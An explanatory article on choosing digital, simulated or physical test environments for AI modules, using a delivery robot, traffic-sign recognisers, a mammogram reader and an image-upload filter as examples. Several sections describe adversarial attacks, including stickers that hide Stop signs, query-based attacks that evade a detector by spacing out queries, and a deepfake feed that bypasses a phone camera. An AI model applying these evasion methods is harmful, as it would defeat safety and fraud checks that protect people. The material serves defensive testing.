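# Testing AI modules in digital, simulated and physical environments according to how they are deployed

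## The three test environments and the terms needed to compare them

An AI module is a trained component that does one job inside a larger system, such as detecting pedestrians in a camera image or predicting a steering angle. Engineers can look for its failures in three kinds of environment. Digital testing runs the module on stored or altered data. Simulated testing puts the module, or the whole system, inside a software model of its surroundings that responds to its outputs. Physical testing uses real sensors, machines and surroundings. A fault that is obvious in one environment can be invisible in another, so even many tests in the wrong environment can miss a serious fault.

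### One person detector, tested three ways

An imaginary four-wheeled robot delivers parcels along city pavements. A camera on its front takes ten pictures a second. The person detector, a neural network, draws a box around every person in each picture. A separate program, the planner, slows or stops the robot when a box lies in its path.

For a digital test, engineers collect several thousand pictures from the robot's camera, have people draw the correct boxes, and compare the detector's boxes with those. The test uses real pictures and the real detector, but not the planner, the wheels or the street. If the detector overlooks a child in one picture, the next picture stays the same, and engineers don't learn whether the robot would have stopped.

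In a simulated street, a program draws what the camera would show from the robot's current position and passes the picture to the detector. The planner acts on the detector's boxes, and the program calculates how the robot moves and draws the next picture from the new position. The detector and planner can be the same software that runs on the real robot, but the light, lens, tyres and pedestrians are all models. One example is *SidewalkBench* (2026), a set of simulated tests for navigation by camera. Its main platform is a four-wheeled delivery robot, and its scripted pedestrians include one who stands in the middle of the sidewalk and one who faces the robot and makes a stopping gesture.

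A physical test uses the robot itself, with its own camera, computer and brakes. Parts of its surroundings may still be stand-ins. For example, a dummy on a moving platform has a person's outline but does not hesitate or look up from a phone. A laboratory or controlled site can also stand in for the place where the robot was designed to work. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, counts tests at such sites as real-world testing. It treats trials in the place the robot was designed for as a special case, called field-based testing.

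### Open loop and closed loop

Testing is *closed-loop* if the module's outputs affect its later inputs and *open-loop* if they do not. Testing on the stored pictures is open-loop, while testing in the simulated street is closed-loop. A physical test of the whole robot is also closed-loop because, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a robot's actions change both its environment and what it can observe next.

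Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and the detector misses a pedestrian in five consecutive pictures. An open-loop test records five errors. In a closed-loop test, the robot also travels 0.75 metres while the detector makes those errors, and the same five errors can lead to different outcomes. The pedestrian may now fill more of the picture, in which case the detector may recover and the robot may stop late but safely. Or the pedestrian may have left the camera's field of view, in which case the robot drives on.

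Engineers who test spacecraft face the same limit. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) object that traditional checks often feed the software pre-recorded data. Such a check can confirm that the code runs on the flight hardware, but it cannot show how the software's decisions change the vehicle's state over time.

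Some modules barely close a loop. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) gives the example of a network that warns a driver but does not steer. If the driver brakes at the warning, the network's next image changes, so the loop then includes the driver.

### Module-level and system-level failure

A *module-level failure* is a wrong output from the module, such as the detector drawing no box around a person or drawing one around a litter bin. A *system-level failure* is a wrong outcome of the whole system, such as the robot hitting someone or stopping permanently in front of the bin. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses the terms "model-level" and "system-level" for the same distinction.

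Module-level and system-level failures can each occur without the other. The detector may miss a person across the road whom the robot would never have approached. It may also draw every box correctly while the planner brakes too late on a wet slope. A digital test of the detector alone measures only module-level failure, so any claim about collisions based on it also needs an argument about the planner, the brakes and the street. Chur and colleagues note that when a test of the whole robot finds a failure, it is often unclear whether the cause is one component, the interaction between components or the overall design.

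### Robustness, and what disturbs it

*Robustness* is how well a module or system keeps to acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires a robustness claim to name the thing under test, its expected behaviour, the conditions, and an acceptance criterion, which is the threshold between a pass and a fail. For the delivery robot, one claim might be that the detector finds at least 95% of people within ten metres under a stated severity of motion blur. Another might be that the robot stops at least one metre short of a person in light rain. The first claim is about the module and the second is about the system, so evidence for one does not establish the other. Owotogbe and colleagues also stress that robustness is specific to the condition tested, so good performance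 under blur does not establish good performance in fog.

Disturbances fall into two classes according to whether anybody intends the failure.

- A *corruption* is an input change of a kind that occurs without an attacker. Raindrops on the robot's lens, blur from a bumpy kerb and electronic noise at dusk are all corruptions. Engineers can imitate many of them by altering stored pictures.
- An *adversarial perturbation* is an input change that someone chooses deliberately to make the module fail. Examples are a pattern printed on a jacket so that the detector overlooks the wearer, or a set of small pixel changes computed for one stored picture. A test of this kind also needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. A person on the pavement can wear the jacket but probably cannot edit the camera's files.

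*Operating conditions* are the places, weather, users and tasks for which the system is meant to work. The robot's might be the pavements of one town, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at walking pace. Makers of automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for much the same thing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, includes in this domain limits of geography, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. If the robot fails in deep snow, it has failed outside its operating conditions. That failure matters if the robot might meet snow anyway, but it does not refute a claim that the robot works in light rain. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the disturbances worth testing depend on the system's design and on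 where it will run.

### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely a test environment reproduces the features of deployment that matter to the result. A simulator with crude graphics and an accurate model of tyres and brakes may have high fidelity for testing stopping distance and low fidelity for testing whether a system detects people in shadow. A single fidelity rating for a simulator is therefore not very informative. Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Software Engineering for Robotics*, describe simulators ranging from fast ones that approximate the world with simple mathematical models to slower ones with sophisticated physics and graphics engines. Developers choose between them according to purpose, required accuracy and cost. Friction, slip during contact, wear, and differences between supposedly identical machines remain hard to model.

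The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between what a system does in simulation and what it does physically under matched conditions. Tests in simulation or on stored data can disagree with physical tests in two ways. A *false alarm* is a failure that appears in the simulated or stored-data test but not in the physical one. For example, a simulated robot may stop at a badly drawn shadow that no real camera would record. A *miss* is a physical failure that the other test did not show, as when low sun blinds the real camera but the simulator had no glare. Here both terms describe the test, although detection specialists also use them for a detector's own errors.

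### Software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop

Mixed test setups fall between fully simulated and fully physical environments. Real parts replace modelled ones a few at a time, while a simulator supplies the rest.

*Software-in-the-loop* testing runs the system's actual code on ordinary computers connected to a simulator. The simulated street above is an example, provided that the detector and planner are the code that will ship. This kind of testing leaves out the robot's own computer, which may be slower. If the simulated clock waits for the detector, the test also hides the effect of any delay. SidewalkBench, for example, uses synchronised testing to make results reproducible, but acknowledges that models differ widely in how fast they compute, which could change the outcome in real deployment.

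*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects some of the final hardware to a simulator. For the delivery robot, engineers would place its computer on a bench and feed it simulated pictures through the camera connection. The computer runs the detector and planner at full speed and sends out motor commands, which the simulator uses to draw the next picture. Testing can now reveal overheating, dropped pictures and late commands, but not the effects of rain on the lens, because the setup has no physical camera.

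Hobbs and colleagues divide this transition into smaller steps. The first is *processor-in-the-loop* testing, in which the flight processor runs the control software and a simulator sends it observations in the format that the spacecraft would use. The processor returns an action, and the simulator computes the result. The next step adds a control board and reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. The processor commands the board, which drives the wheels and sends information to a simulation on a separate computer. The simulation calculates the spacecraft's new state and returns it to the processor. Running the software on the flight processor with only a prepared input would test integration, timing and computing load, but not behaviour.

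Using real machinery also brings back some of the danger. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a setup with real flight controllers, sensors and actuators in the loop, and calls for power isolation to prevent accidental startup.

Engineers can also do the reverse and test a whole physical machine in a partly virtual world. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real vehicle drives on a track or test bed while a simulator supplies some of its surroundings. For example, the delivery robot could cross an empty yard while software inserts pedestrians into its camera images. Hobbs and colleagues describe robot arms and drones that reproduce the path of a simulated spacecraft, with one metre in the laboratory standing for 1,000 metres in space. A one-centimetre error by the robot arm therefore becomes ten metres in the simulation. They consider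 this a benefit because it exposes the software to significant noise from a physical source.

A report on any of these arrangements should therefore list which parts were real. Readers cannot tell from the term "hardware-in-the-loop" alone whether the camera was real.

### The same words with other meanings

Authors do not use these labels consistently. The European Commission defines "virtual testing" as testing with one or more simulation models, but its definition of open-loop testing also uses the term "virtual environment" and gives recorded traffic as the example. Replayed data and a responsive simulated street therefore both count as virtual. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change these definitions. "Digital" is also ambiguous, because a "digital twin" is usually a detailed simulation, as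 it is for Hobbs and colleagues.

"Offline" and "online" cause worse confusion. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses "offline" for testing a network as a separate unit in an open loop, and "online" for testing it inside an application in a closed loop, usually with a simulator. In field testing, Chur and colleagues use "offline" for tests on a separate copy of the system and "online" for tests on the deployed system itself. A run in the simulated street is therefore online in the 2019 sense but not in Chur and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't use a deployed robot.

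A test's type depends on whether the module's outputs affected later inputs and whether real sensors and machines took part, whatever the test is called. In digital testing, no world responds to the outputs, even if the stored images came from a simulator. In simulated testing, a software world responds to the outputs. Software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop tests count as simulated as long as that world supplies the surroundings. Physical testing uses real sensors, machines and surroundings.

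### The environments compared

The table takes the delivery robot's three tests in their pure forms.

| | Digital | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per test | Lowest, once people have collected and labelled the data | Computing time, plus the work of building and checking the simulator | Highest: staff, site, equipment, and resets between runs |
| Number of tests possible | As many as the data and computing power allow | Many, though large numbers of detailed scenes need a great deal of computing | A limited number per day |
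| Control and repeatability | Very high: the same file supplies the same input | High, but results can differ from one computer to another | Low: weather, hardware and people vary between runs |
| Realism | Real pictures, if a real camera took them; no consequences | Consequences, but modelled sensors, physics and people | Highest, though dummies and closed sites are still stand-ins |
| Danger during the test | None | None | Injury, damage to property, damage to the robot |
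| Failures it cannot show | Late braking, errors that build up, failed recovery | Whatever the model omits, such as wear, odd friction or unexpected human behaviour | Rare events, scenes too dangerous to stage, conditions nobody tried |

Physical tests take time, and Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue, so a person often has to supervise the robot and reset it. Simulators avoid these problems, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends them for combinations of people, lighting, communication delays and worn hardware that would be expensive or unsafe to arrange physically. The paper reserves physical tests for behaviour that depends on the robot's body, contact and timing.

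Even a realistic test covers only the conditions in which it is run. Twenty safe runs past volunteers on a dry afternoon provide little evidence about safety on a wet evening. Another survey titled *Physical AI* (2026), subtitled "Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges", makes the general point that physical evidence "remains bounded by the tested conditions and exposure".

### How roboticists use them

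Chur and colleagues report that developers commonly use simulation during development and real-world testing for validation. Physical tests tend to come late because they usually need a complete robot. In the survey's running example, a restaurant robot must carry an order to a table without collisions, never exceed 0.8 metres per second and stop within 0.3 metres of the table. Developers could test the velocity controller or the obstacle detector alone with simulated sensor inputs, then the navigation components together, then the whole robot on a run from kitchen to table, and finally the robot among diners.

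Published research on test environments deals mostly with simulation. The survey by Chur and colleagues includes 59 papers on test environments, the largest group in its classification of environments, levels, types and activities of testing. Of these, 43 deal with simulation and 13 with real-world testing. These figures count papers, not the tests companies run in each environment. The figure of 13 also understates research on physical testing, because the survey lists field-based testing separately as a technique, with 41 papers, in a category that includes replay of field data as well as trials on site. The selection of papers also depended partly on judgement. When pairs of members of the survey team independently screened the same 60 titles, they agreed on only half of them, and on 71% of 160 abstracts, before discussing the rest.

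Only three papers in this literature cover unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and only seven cover integration tests, which check that components work together. Chur and colleagues are worried by this and want systematic testing to start earlier in development, when a fault is easier to trace to the component that caused it.

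## Choosing the environment from how the system is deployed

To choose a test environment, testers start with a claim about the deployed system, for example that the delivery robot stops at least one metre short of a person in light rain. They then narrow the choice by answering four questions about the deployment.

1. Where can a disturbance or an attacker enter: the data file, the sensor's view, or the machine?
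2. Do the module's outputs change its later inputs?
3. What hardware and processing stand between the world and the module?
4. What does a failure cost?

Testing in an environment cannot support the claim if the environment leaves out the part of the deployment where the failure would arise. It may still help engineers find bugs or support a narrower claim. It is usually best to start with the cheapest environment that includes that part.

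### Where a disturbance can enter

*Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes two ways an adversary can attack a vehicle's AI, which are to alter the data stored in the vehicle's memory or to alter the scene its sensors capture. JRC staff demonstrated an attack on the scene by putting a sticker on a Stop sign, which a recognition system then classified as an end-of-speed-limit sign.

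Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, express the difference between digital and physical attacks in symbols. In a digital attack, the module receives *x* + *δ*, where *x* is the picture as an array of pixel values and *δ* is the attacker's change, which can affect any pixel. In a physical attack, the attacker controls only part of the scene, such as a sticker, so the change is *M*·*δ*, where the mask *M* is 1 on the sticker and 0 everywhere else. The attacker makes this change before the camera takes the picture, so printing, viewing angle, light and sensor noise affect what reaches the module.

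Viewing conditions can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. Hamon and Junklewitz tested a published method for designing adversarial traffic-sign stickers against a simple network trained on German signs. In their digital baseline, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on average. Changing the perspective reduced this to 23%, and combining that change with a slightly rotated sticker, shifted colours and a brighter, more saturated picture reduced it to 7%. They then printed stickers on office paper and tried them on a real Stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting made little difference, but a small change in camera angle could decide whether the attack worked. They tested only one attack method, and the laboratory trial was only qualitative. The method also seemed to overfit to the viewing conditions used to optimise it, so an attacker who prepared for other conditions might do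 better.

The third way problems can reach an AI module is through the machine itself. An attacker might replace a robot's firmware, and even without an attacker, a brake can wear or a processor can overheat. Tests that use only stored pictures don't include these problems.

If the threat is an altered file, a digital test can reproduce it exactly. If the disturbance enters through the sensor's view, a digital test can screen for weaknesses, but testers eventually have to put the disturbance in front of the real sensor. Faults in the machine require at least a hardware-in-the-loop test that includes the affected part.

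Attackers may reach a module by a route its designers did not expect. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax fraud in China in which two people used a deepfake app to animate photographs of real individuals. Their customised phone bypassed its own camera and passed the images directly to a facial recognition system. Testers who had only held photographs and masks up to the camera would have missed this attack. The answer to the first question should therefore cover every path data can take to the module, including those that ordinary users never use.

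### Feedback, hardware and the cost of failure

Stored data can be enough to test a module if its outputs don't change its later inputs. If they do, any claim about the final outcome needs a closed-loop test. Some systems fall in between because they remember earlier outputs but don't act on them. Testers can examine these with stored sequences, but not with single images.

The third question is easier to answer if testers write down the whole chain from the world to the module: lens, sensor, image-processing software, compression and computer. They can then check whether the test data already contain each link's effect, and whether that link varies between sites or over time. For example, the effect of the robot's lens is present in pictures from its own camera but not in pictures from the internet. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) requires separate evidence for each such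 channel. A convincing picture of a gripper holding an object, for instance, is no evidence about contact force.

How much evidence is enough depends on how serious a failure would be. Singh and colleagues accept a coarse simulation for low-stakes debugging, but want evidence for every channel on which a deployment's safety depends. The potential harm also depends on the scale of the deployment. Hamon and Junklewitz estimate that a successful attack on a whole fleet of vehicles could have an impact orders of magnitude greater than an attack on a single vehicle.

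The second is that a failure that is damaging in deployment is also damaging to provoke in a test. Nobody should test whether a robot brakes for a child by sending a child in front of it. The deployments that most need physical evidence are therefore often the ones whose worst cases must be simulated or staged with dummies.

### What each stage of testing adds

Singh and colleagues use "sandbox" to mean any bounded, instrumented experiment with an AI system, from a simulator to a supervised trial. They arrange testing in six stages, each relaxing a different assumption and introducing a new risk or source of error.

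1. An offline benchmark yields error rates but assumes away all feedback.
2. Pure simulation adds feedback. It yields a record of how the situation develops, but brings in whatever errors the simulator contains.
3. Software-in-the-loop testing exposes integration faults in the software that will ship, which may now reach real networks.
4. Hardware-in-the-loop testing yields real timing and real responses to faults, and something can now break.
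5. A supervised field trial brings in real operating conditions while limiting what the system may do. It yields records of incidents and human interventions, at some risk to people and their privacy.
6. Continuous monitoring after release drops the assumption that conditions stay as they were. It can detect drift, provided that somebody acts on the warning, but it requires ongoing data collection.

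Later stages don't make earlier ones redundant, because testers can't recover an unlogged software timing fault from a field trial. They still need physical hardware to measure how fast a relay opens, since even a perfectly repeatable simulation can't establish that.

Singh and colleagues also propose a rule for combining evidence. Reviewers list the kinds of evidence that a claim *D* cannot do without, such as sensing, timing and transfer to the real world. They give each kind *d* a grade *e*(*d*): Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. The claim can then receive no better grade than the lowest of these:

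*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), over every *d* that the claim needs.

In their driving example, a planning system does well in CARLA, a driving simulator. Control over the scenarios is rated Strong and sensing Moderate. Timing and transfer are rated Weak because nobody has measured hardware timing or compared the results with driving on real roads. The claim that the system is safe on city streets is therefore also Weak, however many more miles the system drives in simulation. The narrower claim that it handled the recorded scenarios can still be Strong.

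Singh and colleagues assigned the grades using their own judgement and ran no new experiments. The rule does not produce a probability of safety, and they warn that a full set of Strong grades would not prove a system safe. In practice, the rule helps testers choose the next test, since only better evidence at the lowest grade can raise the cap.

### A service that classifies uploaded images

Suppose a website accepts photographs from the public and uses a neural network to block those that show weapons. Digital testing matches this deployment closely, because an attacker can change any pixel before uploading and the operator has no camera or machine between the attacker and the network. Printing the pictures and photographing them again would make the test less realistic. The test files should still pass through the service's own upload path, because resizing or compression there may weaken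 an alteration.

The attacker sees the service's answer, adjusts the file and tries again, which forms a kind of loop. Eykholt and colleagues measured this loop on a classifier of small images. An attack with full knowledge of the network needed about 7 queries on average, and an attack with access only to the outputs needed about 63. Testers can reproduce this loop by letting an attack program query the service, with no simulated surroundings.

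Such attacks send many nearly identical pictures in quick succession, which makes them easy to detect. Against a network already hardened by training on attacked pictures, the full-knowledge attack succeeded in all 100 trials when queries weren't monitored. With a detector that compared each query with the previous 50, it succeeded in only 7. When the attacker inserted 35 rounds of harmless queries between attempts, the attack succeeded in 25 trials, and with longer gaps it nearly always succeeded. Even so, the service was much harder to attack than the network inside it, so testing the network alone is a poor way to judge the security of the service.

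Real attackers may also use much cruder methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a deployed phishing-page detector in which the few adversarial inputs used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any published attack. A test set for the upload service should include such crude edits alongside computed perturbations.

### A tool that reads mammograms

The answers are quite different for a tool that looks for cancer in breast X-rays. Its output on one woman's scan does not change the next woman's scan. Altered files are possible, but a more common disturbance is a different scanner or an update to the same one.

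*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 machines in the United Kingdom and found wide variation. There were seven models, each with two to seven versions of its workstation software in use, and Siemens machines were set to anything from 80% to 150% of the standard dose. The audit did not run any AI on the images, but it describes an earlier study in which an AI tool recalled about four times as many women for further examination after an image-processing upgrade. The change was hardly visible to the human eye. Readjusting the tool's decision threshold brought the recall rate back to normal.

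Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran both a digital and a physical test of a Google system. On stored mammograms from 115,973 women, the AI found 54% of the cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5%. The researchers then ran it at 12 screening sites, where it read new scans without affecting anyone's care. In the first two weeks it recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, so the team had to reset the AI's threshold.

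The AI still separated cancers from normal scans about as well as before. The threshold was wrong because the team had set it using data from 2016, and by 2023 the scans and the women attending had changed. The stored data contained a hint of this problem. The AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one, a difference that an overall average would have hidden.

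A digital test for such a tool should therefore report results separately for each scanner and software version. Matched images, which show the same patient on different scanners, are better still because they rule out differences between patients. *SCORPION* (2025) provides images of the same tissue patches from five microscope-slide scanners, so any change in a model's output comes from the scanner.

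When no matched images exist, testers can make them by scanning a phantom, an artificial body part. For *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, researchers placed artificial nodules 3 to 12 millimetres wide in a model chest and scanned it three times at each of six combinations of voltage and current. Testers can give a phantom doses and repeated scans that no patient should undergo, but it has foam and resin in place of human tissue.

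Scanner differences don't always matter. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three AI models graded the same slides scanned on three devices. Most slides received identical grades, and most of the rest differed by one step. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, changing how software reconstructed the scans affected the AI's sensitivity but not its specificity, and slice thickness had no substantial effect. Because these effects vary between tools, each hospital needs evidence from its own equipment.

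The minimum is therefore a digital test on recent local scans, followed by a silent run. The silent run counts as an open-loop physical test, because the scanners and patients are real but the AI's outputs have no effect. It cannot show how staff would respond to the AI. Kelly and colleagues calculated that using the AI as the second reader would send 60% more disputed cases for a further human decision, but only live use would show how well people handle them.

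### A traffic-sign recogniser in a car

A sticker on a road sign reaches the system through the camera, so testing it needs a real sign and a real camera. Hamon and Junklewitz also consider an attacker who remotely accesses the cars, or the servers that supply their firmware, and alters images digitally across a fleet. Digital testing suits the altered images, along with ordinary security testing of access to the cars and servers.

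Research on such attacks varies in how close it comes to a car. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, sort it into four levels of concreteness:

- Level I: researchers show a weakness in a type of AI algorithm that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection.
- Level II: they show it on a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs.
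- Level III: they also show it in a vehicle or on a similar testbed.
- Level IV: somebody reports the weakness in a vehicle on the road.

Most of the attacks on vehicle perception and planning that Fernández Llorca and colleagues list are at level II. The only entries that reach level IV are incidents that probably involved no attacker. The levels indicate how closely the evidence reflects real road conditions, not how much harm a weakness could do. A weakness can also appear for the first time at level III or IV, so passing digital tests doesn't show that a vehicle is free of weaknesses.

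Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, took attacks that had worked on academic models and tried them on four commercial car models from best-selling brands. They designed stickers to hide Stop signs and 25 mph signs, using publicly available networks because the cars' own software was secret. Attacks succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, source network and car, a success rate of 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet some attacks worked every time against certain functions, including one whose original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

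Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they store its type and position until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once. Suppose that each attack succeeds half the time at any given moment, so that a test on single pictures would score both at 50%. Over five moments, if they are independent (which real video frames are not), the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the false-sign attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

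Testing the claim that a sticker cannot hide a Stop sign from a particular car requires at least repeated drives towards a real sign in that car. If the car only displays the sign to the driver, engineers can test the memory beforehand with recordings of a car approaching a sign. If the car brakes by itself, they need a closed loop. Wang and colleagues' results cover only hiding attacks by someone without access to the car's software, so they don't show that these cars would withstand an attacker who had it.

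### The delivery robot

The answers about the robot's deployment call for testing in digital, simulated and physical environments. Rain and patterned jackets appear in its camera's view, while worn brakes and an overheated computer are faults in the machine itself. The robot works in a closed loop. How it behaves on the street depends on its camera, small computer, motors and tyres, and a failure can injure someone.

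Digital tests can cover the detector, and simulation can cover thousands of encounters with pedestrians. A hardware-in-the-loop bench can measure the delay between image and motor command, and physical runs can measure the stopping distance on wet slopes.

The closest case in *AI Sandboxes* is a robot arm that shares a workspace with people and uses a learned model to turn camera images and instructions into movements. The arm does well in simulation, and a paired comparison with real trials supports a Moderate grade for transfer on ordinary tasks. Contact forces, timing and resistance to attacks are still graded Weak because nobody has checked them, so the claim that the arm is safe around people is also graded Weak. The same would be true of the delivery robot, even after a million safe simulated walks, if nobody had timed its brakes.

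An independent safeguard can change what needs testing. Suppose a bumper switch cuts power to the motors without involving the detector or its computer. A claim that the robot cannot press hard against a person could then depend mainly on the bumper, and engineers would test its reach, force and response time. The safeguard has to be independent, however. Singh and colleagues give the counterexample of a software stop command that waits in the same blocked message queue as everything else.

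### Whether a worst-case digital test is always safer

Testers might not need to match the environment to the deployment if they could treat the result of a worst-case test as a lower limit on how well the system will do in use. In such a test, an attack program has full access to the network and searches for the most damaging change to each picture. A module that withstands this attack should withstand anything milder.

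There are good reasons to run such tests. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend giving a trusted independent auditor full access to a vehicle's model so that the audit can study the worst-case attacker. Attackers sometimes get that access. Eykholt and colleagues mention a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, that exposed source code and credentials. Researchers have also broken many proposed defences by attacking them with full knowledge of how they worked.

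But the result is a lower limit for the deployed system only under two conditions, neither of which is safe to assume. Every disturbance in deployment must be a change that the attack program can make, and the system must fail only when the module fails.

Testers choose which changes to allow, usually by capping their size with a mathematical measure. A cap that allows tiny changes to every pixel excludes a sticker that changes a few pixels completely. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that there is no scientific consensus on which measure suits cars. They also warn that an attack with full access to the model can give a false sense of security if the testers haven't tailored it to that model.

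The second condition fails whenever the robot's detector is right but the robot brakes too late. Memory can also break it, because a module can score well while the car still behaves badly. If an attack creates a false sign in only 10% of pictures, a car that remembers signs and has 20 independent chances to see it will be fooled 88% of the time.

In other cases the test is too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published sign-hiding attacks with the cars' memory included. Some rates fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network. Eykholt and colleagues argue that excessive pessimism has held back practical defences, because researchers who judge a model in isolation demand near-perfection from it and dismiss monitoring or access limits.

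Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a member of the medical staff who knows how the software works and has seen much or all of the access log. They estimate that in a week a physician would see about 140 of roughly 82,000 access requests. Anyone who could see the rest could probably bypass the software altogether.

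A worst-case digital test is therefore strong evidence for the upload service, where attackers can edit the file. For the car and the robot, it is a cheap way to find weak points, and testers should try to reproduce any failures with real sensors before deciding how serious they are. If the module passes, the result supports a claim only about the module itself under the changes tried, so the physical tests are still needed.

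### Claims and the environments they need

The minimum environment in this table is the cheapest one that could show the claim to be false.

| Claim | Minimum environment | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The upload service blocks altered pictures of weapons | Digital, through the real upload path, with an attack program that sees the answers | Alterations nobody included; attackers who spread queries over many accounts |
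| The mammogram tool keeps an acceptable recall rate at one hospital | Digital on recent local scans, then a silent run on new ones | How staff respond to its output; the next scanner update |
| The sign network withstands pixel changes up to a stated size | Digital, with full access to the network | Stickers, weather, the car's memory and brakes |
| A given sticker cannot hide a Stop sign from this car | Physical: repeated approaches to a real sign in that car | Other stickers, signs and software versions |
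| The robot's detector finds 95% of people within ten metres under stated blur | Digital, on pictures from the robot's camera | Whether the robot stops; rain, glare and other disturbances |
| The robot's software avoids a set of scripted pedestrians | Simulated, software-in-the-loop | Real delays, light and friction; unscripted behaviour |
| The robot's computer sends the stop command in time under full load | Simulated, hardware-in-the-loop | Brakes, tyres and any part that the simulator replaces |
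| The robot stops one metre short of a person in light rain | Physical, with a dummy, on the surfaces and slopes of its route | Heavier rain, rare events, the reactions of real people |

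## Digital testing on recorded and altered inputs

To test the delivery robot's person detector digitally, testers collect pictures that cover the robot's operating conditions, choose disturbances that could occur on the street, decide how severe to make each one, run the detector, and report the results separately for each condition. Running the detector is easy, and the other steps require most of the judgement.

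### Collecting the inputs

Test pictures should come from the robot's own camera and pass through the same processing software as in deployment. If the robot runs at dusk, testers also need pictures taken at dusk.

The number of different people in each condition matters more than the number of files. If the detector finds 95% of 200 people photographed at dusk, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Making 75 altered copies of each picture produces 15,000 files, but they still show the same 200 people.

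### Choosing disturbances that can happen

In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on German road signs. The networks scored 99.0% and 97.4% on unaltered pictures. To decide which alterations to test, the researchers listed what can happen to a sign or a camera on the road. Signs get rotated, hidden, damaged and covered in stickers, lenses get dirty, and light changes with the hour and season. A border-control system that recognises faces would need a shorter list, because its operators can standardise the conditions.

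An altered picture is useful only if the camera could have produced something like it. Unrealistic pictures are a particular risk when software chooses the alterations. AI Singapore's *Robustness Testing of AI Systems* describes DeepHunter, a tool that repeatedly alters an input and keeps the versions that cause errors or activate the network's neurons in new ways. Over many rounds, the changes can add up to a picture that no camera would take, so people have to check that the failures are realistic.

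Testers must also know the correct answer for the altered input. A mirrored "keep right" sign is a "keep left" sign, so a test that kept the old label would count a correct answer as an error. Berghoff and colleagues therefore mirrored only signs whose meaning stayed the same. Heavy blur can erase a distant child from the picture. A detector can't fairly be marked wrong for missing her, but she is still on the pavement and the robot is still a danger to her, so testers should keep such pictures and report them separately.

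Simple alterations can also make a network seem more robust than it is. Berghoff and colleagues' two networks both scored at least 93.9% when the whole picture became brighter or darker. They did much worse when some parts became brighter and others darker, which is closer to what sunlight and shadow do to a real sign. Combined alterations are also harder. The robustness score was 94.7% when signs were shifted, 93.0% when they were rescaled, and 85.5% when they were both shifted and rescaled.

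### Setting the severity

Testers should derive the severity of a disturbance from the deployment wherever they can. If the robot turns at 30 degrees per second and its camera has a shutter time of 1/60 of a second at dusk, the view sweeps through half a degree during each exposure. For a camera that spreads 60 degrees across 1,200 pixels, half a degree is 10 pixels, so the dusk test should include motion blur 10 pixels long. In bright daylight, with a shutter time of 1/1,000 of a second, the blur would be less than one pixel.

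Some disturbances, such as drops on the lens, have no such formula. Testers can instead photograph a few scenes with a wet and a dry lens, then adjust the computed drops until they degrade the dry pictures about as much as the real drops degraded the wet ones. Testing beyond the expected severity also helps, because it shows how much margin remains before the detector falls below its acceptance criterion.

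### Running the module and reporting by condition

Testers run the module on each picture in its original and altered versions, so that any difference in output comes from the alteration. They also have to choose how to score the results. Berghoff and colleagues considered only pictures that the network classified correctly before any change, and counted a picture as robust if the network also classified every variation in the stated range correctly. Under this rule, a sign that the network recognises at 30 of 31 tested angles counts as a failure, whereas an average over the angles would give it 97%. Two reports on "robustness to rotation" can therefore give very different scores for the same network.

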